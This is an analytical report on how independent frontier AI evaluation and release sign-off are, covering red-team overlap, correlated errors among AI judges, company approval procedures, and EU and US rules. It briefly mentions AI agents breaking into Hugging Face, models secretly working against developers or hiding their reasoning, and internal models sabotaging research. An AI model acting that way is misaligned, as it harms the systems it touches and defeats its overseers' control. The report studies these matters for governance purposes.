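People who test a model for prejudice against their own group may find the work distressing. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans from less prestigious regional universities to get a model to produce stereotypes about people like them. The participants drew on discrimination they had experienced to test the model, and many found the work empowering, but it also caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group. The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show whether the participants found more than other testers would have. In the Punjab part of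 the image project, roughly 39% of the students used the counsellor the researchers provided. A company that recruits testers for their experience of prejudice should therefore budget for support as well as pay.

### Estimating what nobody found

Two teams that search separately can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one team finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the faults in the model, its 30 faults imply a total of 100. In general, the estimated total is

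*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found and *m* is the number they share. Together the teams have found 58 different faults (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain unfound.

This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of the next catch carries a mark. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65 to 130 faults.

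The main assumption is that a fault one team has found is no easier for the other team to find than any other fault. In practice, some faults are easy for everyone, and this makes the estimate too low. Suppose the model really has 20 easy faults and 150 hard ones:

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| First team finds | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Second team finds | 12 | 18 | 30 |
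| Both teams find | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Within each column, the teams' findings are unrelated, and the totals are the same as before. But the model has 170 faults, so 112 remain unfound instead of 42. Most of the overlap comes from the easy faults, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. Shared training has the same effect if it leads both teams to look in the same places.

Specialisation causes the opposite error, an overestimate of the number of faults. A biology team and a security team may have no findings in common, and the formula then divides by zero. The method works best when both teams test for the same kind of risk.

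The teams must also agree on what counts as one fault. Treating every prompt in the image project and the earlier contest as a separate fault would give an estimate of almost 600,000 faults, because only 83 prompts match between the two. But thousands of differently worded prompts might lead to the same fault, such as a model giving every Indian goddess a guitar.

If two teams report nearly the same faults, a company could ask a third team with different training to search the same area. If most of what the third team finds is new, the first two probably agreed because they were alike, not because they had found most of the faults. To use any of these methods, the company has to keep each team's list separate and stop the teams from sharing results until they have all finished.

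### Evaluators with the same background

Frontier models are so new that few people have experience of testing them, and many of those people have worked for the companies that make them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter praised the UK AI Security Institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute used its own headhunters, pay that was unusually high for government, and trips to California. The experts urged the EU to learn from its example.

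Hiring former employees of AI companies is a good way for a government institute to get expertise. Someone who has tested models at OpenAI will know how to get the best performance out of one, while an inexperienced tester may prompt a model badly and conclude that it is harmless. But an institute staffed by former employees could share the companies' blind spots even if it has no stake in their success.

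The code's list of qualifications could strengthen this tendency because it includes having designed a widely used evaluation method. Such methods make results comparable, but a method's gaps affect everyone who uses it. None of the sources here measures how closely the errors of human evaluators at different institutions are correlated. A company could reduce the risk by choosing at least one outside team whose members learned to test models elsewhere or come from a field such as medicine. The Korean study cites earlier research in which medical professionals on red teams found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

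### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Shared errors are easier to measure in AI judges, which companies use to score the thousands of answers that an evaluation can produce. Researchers can give many models the same questions and compare their mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

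Chance is a low bar for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people would also match more than a third of the time. But whatever causes shared errors, a judge that would have made the same mistake as the model it is marking marks that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. In tests of dangerous abilities, an older judge might therefore mark a new model's correct answer as wrong, making the model look less capable than it is.

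Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. If there are two possible answers, two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²). The measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

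so two such models that agree on 91% of questions score 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. The full version also takes into account how confident the models are in each answer.

Nine judge models then marked 39 models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the judges were fairly capable and better models resemble them more. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

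Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Companies are likely to rely more on AI judges as models improve and people find it harder to spot their errors, but the judges' own mistakes may also become more alike.

Using several AI models as judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, the nine were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges. In one set of questions, they were wrong on 9% of those where all nine agreed, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The best single judge roughly matched or outperformed the whole panel. Keeping only the best model from each family made the panel slightly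 less independent, because the best models failed on the same hard questions.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better answer in two sets of pairs, one on general tasks and one on safety.

| Panel of AI judges | Worth in independent judges (general, safety) | Majority is right (general, safety) |
|---|---|---|
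| Five small open models | 2.8, 2.3 | 71%, 69% |
| Three Gemini models | 1.6, 1.8 | 88%, 65% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4, 1.4 | 93%, 68% |
| All eleven | 3.8, 3.1 | 92%, 71% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies, yet their errors on the general tasks had a correlation of 0.56. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors much more independent, but slightly reduced its accuracy on the general tasks, where the three leading models rarely erred. The mixed panel did best on the safety pairs, though it led the five small open models by only about seven answers out of 300.

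The correlation between the leading models may be overstated. If the answer key is wrong, every good judge will seem to make the same mistake, and judges that are right 92% of the time make so few real errors that a few faulty answers in the key can greatly raise the measured correlation. If 3% of the key were wrong and the judges' real errors were unrelated, the measured correlation would still be about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key had little effect on a panel of ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong far more often. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, but its data couldn't separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct marks.

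People may judge more independently of one another than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same questions. But the comparison favours people because the study defined the correct answer as the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

Hossain and colleagues recommend testing a panel of AI judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers before using it, to see which mistakes the judges share. For a frontier model, specialists would have to supply those answers, so a company that replaced its biologists with AI judges would still need biologists to check whether the judges make the same mistakes about biology.

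## Sign-off: who approves a model and how far they judge independently

At the leading laboratories, the executives who run the company also decide whether its models are safe enough to use. Boards, trusts and outside reviewers mostly give advice beforehand or learn of the decision afterwards. The people with the most varied careers and the fewest financial ties tend to be least involved in the decision.

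### How four companies decide

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers every publicly released model and some that only staff use. Anthropic's own experts draft it, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models. They share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards. The Trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic and elect most of its directors.

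A new model can come out between two reports. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments, so one person's approval may sometimes be enough.

The board and the trust must give their own approval only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk". For example, if Anthropic's model could help someone make a pathogen but three rival models could help just as much, Anthropic might argue that releasing its model adds little danger. If every company reasoned this way, all of them could release dangerous models, so it makes sense to require a second opinion. But the procedure doesn't specify who judges whether the argument relies heavily on marginal risk, and if the two executives do, they also decide whether they need anyone else's approval.

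Anthropic's approvers now have to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and reasonable people can disagree about that more easily than about whether a safeguard is in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version removed the promise to do so regardless of what its rivals did. The company argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the world could end up less safe.

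At OpenAI, more people take part, but executives still make the final decision. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group can recommend approving a release, or ask for more tests or stronger protection.

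OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise this framework, but it doesn't seem to have published a new version by the end of November. *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the old thresholds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, offered some initial guidelines and said that the framework that would codify them was unfinished. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, gives an overview of safeguards from training to release. The old division of roles presumably stands until a replacement comes out.

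Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan when a test result suggests that a model may be close to a dangerous ability. One or more of three standing councils then approve the plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework does not specify which of them must approve it.

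Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, gives the release decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve it. The framework doesn't name the team's members.

### Separating product work from risk monitoring

The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed and Meta has not, addresses the obvious problem with these arrangements. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for the most severe risks into four roles:

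- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board or another suitably independent body.
- *Ownership* belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- *Support and monitoring* belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- *Assurance* belongs to someone who can tell the overseers whether the system works, such as the head of internal audit.

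The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Suppose the head of product has promised customers a model by June, and a test in May gives a worrying result. That person has a strong reason to call the result a fluke, while a risk officer with no launch date to meet has less reason. A company that divides the roles this way is presumed to comply with the measure, though it may try to show compliance by other means.

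Measure 8.3 of the code concerns a "healthy risk culture". Staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, and the people who assess risk should have enough independence, and the right incentives, to assess it without bias. Anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns would be one sign of such a culture.

Both measures deal mainly with interests and don't address the mix of people in each role. The risk officer and the head of product may have doctorates in the same field, have worked together for ten years and share the same idea of what a dangerous model looks like.

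### The people on these bodies

Some approvers are anonymous, so the table lists only people whose membership is public. It gives the date of the information where no later list was available.

| Body | Role | Publicly known members |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two approvers | Decide | Dario Amodei, chief executive, trained in physics and biophysics; Jared Kaplan, physicist (named Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024) |
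| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors, approves in one case | Ben Bernanke, economist; Richard Fontaine, national security expert; Christopher Stubbs, physicist; others |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | No published list |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees | Zico Kolter, computer scientist; Adam D'Angelo, technology executive; Paul Nakasone, retired general; Nicole Seligman, lawyer (late 2025) |
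| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Reviews and approves plans | Shane Legg, AI researcher, who leads it (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews and approves plans | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, executives, who chair it (April 2025) |
| Meta's leadership team | Decides | None named |

OpenAI's committee had four members from four professions, so its Blau index was 0.75, the highest possible for a group of four. The three trustees listed for Anthropic also come from different fields, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, but the company's two approvers both trained as physicists. None of the people in the table is a virologist, although all four companies consider the risk of biological weapons. Amodei has some background in biology, from a doctorate in biophysics and later research at Stanford's medical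 school.

At OpenAI, the membership of the Safety Advisory Group probably matters most, because the group sees the evidence and makes the recommendation. When OpenAI set it up in 2023, the company's leaders were to appoint its members. Advisers chosen by the decision-makers may well be frank. Outsiders can't calculate any diversity index for the group, or check how many members come from safety research and how many from product teams.

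The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's trust has the right expertise for its job, describing it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The appointment of Bernanke, a former central banker, fits that description. Anthropic's announcement (2026) stresses his knowledge of financial crises and of how economies respond to shocks. That knowledge could help the trust judge whether a company is fooling itself about rare disasters, but not whether a test for deception works.

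### Why an index says little about two people

The Blau index of a two-person group is 0 if both members fall in the same category and 0.5 if they don't. Amodei and Kaplan score 0 for field of training, if biophysics counts as physics, and 0.5 for job title, because one is chief executive and the other chief science officer. Replacing either with a lawyer would raise the training score from 0 to 0.5. Because the index can take only these two values, it adds nothing to the statement that both trained in physics.

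Measures of inequality don't capture independence here either. According to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, Amodei owns roughly 240.6 million Anthropic shares and Kaplan 242.4 million. The Gini coefficient for the pair is 0.002, almost perfect equality, but the size of the holdings matters for their independence, and both are enormous. Each $1 rise in the share price makes each of them about $240 million richer on paper, so if a delay would lower the price, both have the same reason to avoid one. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal financial motive but not necessarily their wish for the company to succeed.

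They also share much of their past. All seven co-founders disagreed with OpenAI's executives over how to build AI, and left to start Anthropic in 2021. People who have worked together that long can be blunt with one another, and they may spot a colleague's wishful thinking sooner than a stranger would. But the founders chose one another partly because they agreed about AI, so where that shared view is wrong, they will probably all make the same mistake.

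A second approver adds less protection when the two approvers' errors are correlated. Suppose each would overlook a particular danger 20% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, both would overlook it nearly 17% of the time, which is little better than one person deciding alone. Nobody has measured the real correlation. The calculation also assumes that either approver can stop the release, but Anthropic's procedure doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

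Kaplan is both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer. A chief science officer is responsible for research, so someone in that post wouldn't fit the description of an executive who monitors risk in Measure 8.1 of the code. Anthropic could comply by giving the monitoring role to another executive and treating the Responsible Scaling Officer as an owner of the risk. The company's policy doesn't use the code's terms, so it leaves unclear which role the officer has.

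### How much power the disinterested people have

The trustees come closest to having nothing to gain or lose. They own no shares in Anthropic, and they can change who runs the company by electing directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to work through those directors. That would take much longer than approving a model.

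The founders also keep a good deal of power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, an entity owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put increasing pressure on this structure.

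At OpenAI the interests are different. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received no shares in the company's 2025 restructuring, but like any chief executive, he has a reputation riding on the next model. D'Angelo, who sits on the board's safety committee, runs Quora, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its app Poe. D'Angelo looks like an outsider, but Quora benefits when OpenAI releases good models. This doesn't mean D'Angelo has judged any model badly.

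### Outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also had the right to request a review at any time and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

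The reviewers must be experienced in evaluating dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. They must also have good reasons to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies shouldn't be chosen. Finally, they must have no conflict of interest. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and all their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also must not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there.

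The rule on shared homes makes sense because AI safety researchers in San Francisco form a fairly small social circle. The conditions are stricter about conflicts of interest than about correlated errors. A reviewer who had worked with the report's writers for five years could still meet every condition.

Reviewers also comment only after the two executives have approved the report. They receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing reviews before the board and trust consider a report, but hasn't promised to. A late review can still change the next decision, and it gives the executives a reason to be careful, since someone competent will publicly criticize flaws in their reasoning.

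In one such exchange in the autumn, METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, as a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes it. A useful reviewer might do this, because a poor method that gives the right answer once may not do so again.

OpenAI went further in one respect in November by bringing outside assessors into the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each one does. Apollo Research looks for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models as they train, and Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Because the firms use different methods, they are more likely to find different faults than if they all ran versions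 of the same test.

Still, all four are specialist AI organisations. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk report and tested Anthropic's models, and Apollo has tested Google's models. If one of the four overlooks a kind of problem, several companies may miss it too.

None of the four has a vote on releases, and OpenAI keeps some control over what they publish. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that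 Altman promised in September.

### Does background predict tolerance of risk?

A company might hope that a more mixed committee would be more cautious. The best-known evidence comes from outside AI, in a survey that James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported in 1994. About 1,500 Americans rated 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men consistently saw less danger than white women or men and women of other ethnicities did, a pattern researchers call the "white male effect".

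Most of the gap came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks very low. They were better educated, richer and more conservative than the other participants, and put more trust in institutions. The remaining white men gave ratings much closer to everyone else's, so being white and male was a poor guide to how any one person rated the risks.

Dan Kahan and colleagues offered a cultural explanation in 2007, based on a survey of about 1,800 Americans. They argued that people tend to dismiss a danger if taking it seriously would threaten activities that give people like them status. In their data, the low ratings of environmental and gun risks came mainly from white men who favoured hierarchy or disliked interference with individuals. In Sweden, Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid (2011) found no real difference in how men and women of Swedish background saw risks, while people with foreign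 backgrounds saw more risk. If sex itself made people tolerant of risk, the gap should have appeared in Sweden too.

The pattern may not carry over to AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists best known for warning that AI could escape human control, are white men. Status could also have the opposite effect at a laboratory. In a team that admires its members for taking catastrophe seriously, someone who dismisses a danger might lose standing.

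Male AI specialists were more often optimistic about AI than female specialists in a Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 AI experts in the United States, published in April 2025. Of the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women. Both shares were well above the general public's 17%.

A committee of eight drawn from experts like these would include 4.7 optimists on average if 18% of its members were women, and 4.0 if half were. One optimist fewer could matter in a close vote, but the two committees would usually be similar. Expecting AI to benefit the country over 20 years is also quite different from being willing to release a particular model next week. Pew drew its experts from people who had spoken at or written for AI conferences, so they may also differ from a laboratory's approvers.

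In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The Blau index of diversity for this belief is 0.16 among staff and 0.48 among the public, out of a possible 0.5. If a company picked four people at random from staff like these, all four would share the expectation 69% of the time (0.91 to the power of 4). Four randomly chosen members of the public would all share it 2% of the time.

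The staff may be right, since they see models that the public doesn't, and someone who expects rapid progress may be more worried about a release. But judging by the figures, approvers from inside the company are likely to have the same expectations about the future, whatever their sex or nationality. Those who turn out to be wrong will mostly be wrong in the same direction. A committee that wants someone to question its expectations is more likely to find that person outside the company.

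Political donations are a public but incomplete measure of staff opinion. American campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in total. Employees of the country's technology companies have mostly supported Democrats in recent elections. But the records leave out everyone who gave little or nothing, and foreign staff without permanent residence are not allowed to donate. A few rich donors can also distort the totals. In 2025, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a group that supports Donald Trump, far more than thousands of ordinary donations combined.

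Party affiliation is a weak clue to views on AI risk. Two employees who gave to the same Democratic senator may disagree about whether a model that hid its reasoning in a test is safe to release. To learn how its approvers differ, a company could give each of them the same ten past test results and ask them separately which would have justified a delay. Their answers would be far more informative than their donations.

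### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's decision to slow its own work in August 2026 gives some idea of what happens when safety conflicts with a schedule. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that.

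OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its existing framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level, so the episode is decent evidence that a threshold set in advance can make executives stop even when stopping is expensive. It provides little evidence about the value of a varied committee, because OpenAI's account leaves out what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether its members disagreed, and whether the leadership overruled anyone.

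Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models in the same few days. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios calls this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. The companies were judging different models under different policies, so the contrast doesn't show that either group of executives is more careful. Testing that would require giving both groups the same evidence about the same model.

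### Staff who disagree

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes disagreement inside the two companies in November, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with their internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees of several laboratories felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

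Two dozen sources can show that the disagreement exists, but not how common it is. The companies have thousands of staff, and worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones. The sources may also see only part of the evidence, since a researcher who watches a model misbehave in one test may not know about the safeguards another team has built. The sources' claim about profit concerns what executives might do, and the companies hadn't released the models in question.

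An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. If that is right, executives sometimes act on such worries. The replies don't show whether they act because staff object or because they had already reached the same view.

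Anthropic has unusually good formal channels for dissent. At least 200 employees see the full final Risk Report. Staff can report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and at least one executive who receives these reports must not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. A board member must also receive any report about that officer. The company promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

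These channels suit complaints that someone broke a rule. An employee who thinks the executives followed every rule and still made a bad decision has no breach to report, and many of the people Mills describes seem to be in that position. A short anonymous poll asking the 200 readers whether they would approve the report would show how widely staff share the executives' view, and the board could see the result before a release. Under Measure 8.3 companies may already survey staff on whether they feel able to speak up, so this would add only one question.

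The laboratories might also keep their most powerful models for internal use, which people at both companies were discussing. This would remove some risks but leave others, such as a model sabotaging the research it helps with. It would make sign-off harder to observe, because no customers would find faults and there might be no system card. Anthropic's policy partly covers this case, because it requires Risk Reports to include internal models that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

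### Small expert bodies or broader ones

The best argument for a small group is that it can decide quickly. In the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, software checks models during training and alerts staff if one seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, and a large committee that meets weekly couldn't act that fast.

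Secrecy is another reason, because a report on how a model breaks into networks would help criminals, and each additional reader could leak it. This is a sound reason not to publish everything, but a weaker one for limiting approval to two people at a company that already shows the full report to at least 200.

Small groups also make it clear who is responsible if a model causes harm. A single officer who signed is easy to identify, whereas each of twenty committee members can say they went along with the rest. But this matters little unless someone can hold the signer to account. At Anthropic that would be the board, and the trust elects most of its members. Neither the board nor the trust approves an ordinary report in advance.

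Broader bodies have the advantage that their members may make different mistakes, and they can include people whom the company doesn't pay. They also have a better claim to decide how much risk other people should bear. Specialists should judge whether a model can design a virus, but not whether faster medical research is worth a small chance of an epidemic. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument, because it suggests in its policy's recommendations for the whole industry that third parties should eventually decide whether developers' arguments for safety are good enough.

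Adding members can still make decisions worse. A large committee may contain several people who can't judge the evidence and defer to the one who can, so its effective number of reviewers barely rises. And if every member can block a release, sound models will often get stuck. One compromise is to let any two members force a delay. Take five independent reviewers who each have a 30% chance of spotting a real fault and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound model:

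| Objections needed for a delay | Real fault causes a delay | Sound model delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 41% |
| Two | 47% | 8% |
| Three | 16% | 1% |

The best rule depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a missed fault could cause an epidemic and a delay costs two weeks' revenue, delaying 41% of sound models may be acceptable. For a model whose worst fault is rude language, even a rule that delays release after two objections may be too strict.

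Speed matters much more for stopping a model than for releasing one. A few people on call can halt a training run within the hour, and if they are wrong the company loses some time and money. Releasing a model is rarely as urgent, and a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. So there is a good case for letting a very small group stop a model but requiring a broader group, including some people with no stake in the company, to approve its release. Anthropic's policy comes close to this only when marginal risk is central to the argument. For ordinary reports, the same two executives can hold a model back or let it go ahead.

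## What laws and standards require, encourage and forbid

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a frontier developer to employ a diverse team, though both have guidance that encourages it. The EU sets binding rules for the membership of its own expert panel and for the boards of large listed companies. American law forbids employers to choose staff by sex or race, and wanting a more diverse team is rarely a defence. Companies in both places may still choose people for what they know.

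### Voluntary standards

The best-known American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. Its provision GOVERN 3.1 recommends that "a diverse team" inform decisions about AI risk, and gives demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds as examples of diversity. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) argues that this improves decisions because people in diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly, which helps bring problems to light. Another provision, MAP 1.2, recommends demographic diversity and broad expertise among the people who work out how a system will be used, and a record of who took part.

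The framework is voluntary and sets no minimum. Its provision on independence, MEASURE 1.3, is just as loose because it accepts either independent assessors or "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers". An engineer from another team at the same company would qualify, even though they would gain as much from a release as the developers and would probably have the same blind spots.

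GOVERN 3.1 may be changed or removed. In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework*. In late August 2026, NIST's web page for the framework still described the revision as in progress.

The effect will depend on how literally NIST takes the instruction. The heading above GOVERN 3.1 refers to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" and will almost certainly have to change. But if NIST deleted only the word "demographics" from the provision, the provision would still recommend a mix of disciplines and experience. NIST has made this kind of edit before. According to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025), early drafts of another NIST document used the word "equity"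 more than 30 times, and NIST dropped it from the final version.

Industry groups have defended the framework, but not this part specifically. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the government to keep its "core structure and functions". They valued it as a common language that companies had already invested in. If GOVERN 3.1 were removed, an international counterpart would remain, since NIST has matched it to guidance on human resources in ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that the White House doesn't control.

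Article 95 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, tells regulators to help draw up voluntary codes of conduct, which may include a commitment to inclusive and diverse development teams. The codes should have clear objectives and performance indicators, so a developer that adopted one would at least have to decide how to measure its teams' diversity. The accompanying *Recital 165*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds "gender balance" and extends the encouragement from AI systems to the models underneath them. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty. The separate code of practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed covers evaluators' expertise but doesn't set a demographic mix.

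### The EU's expert panel

The EU is more exacting about the people who advise its own regulators. Its scientific panel helps to enforce the AI Act and can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a general-purpose model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Act requires "fair gender and geographical representation" on the panel, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the details:

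- The panel has at most 60 members, with up-to-date expertise in AI, its effects or another relevant field, such as fundamental rights.
- Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets between one and three members, if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields.
- Nationals of those 30 countries hold at least four-fifths of the seats.
- When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one from the underrepresented gender.
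- Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term.

The Commission announced the first 60 members of the panel on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its list includes nationals of 37 countries, and 49 of the 60 members come from the 30 favoured countries, one more than the minimum. The Blau index for nationality is 0.967, the same as for 30 equally common nationalities. Yet the panel doesn't represent the EU's population in proportion, and the Commission didn't design it to. Germany has roughly 150 times as many people as Malta but three times as many members. The list gives no count by sex.

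Like Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers, the rules address conflicts of interest more than correlated errors. The ban covers a member's own employment and contracts, and members must publicly declare any other interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them. Former employees of AI companies may join, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which assesses OpenAI's models.

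The voting rule may waste some of the panel's expertise. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission can assign a task to one lead member and two contributors. If those three found a danger, they would have to persuade 28 colleagues, many of them from other fields, to issue an alert. Asking the Commission to demand information from a developer takes only a third of the panel, or 20 members. There is a good case for a lower threshold for alerts too, because an alert prompts regulators to look at a model more closely and doesn't take it off the market.

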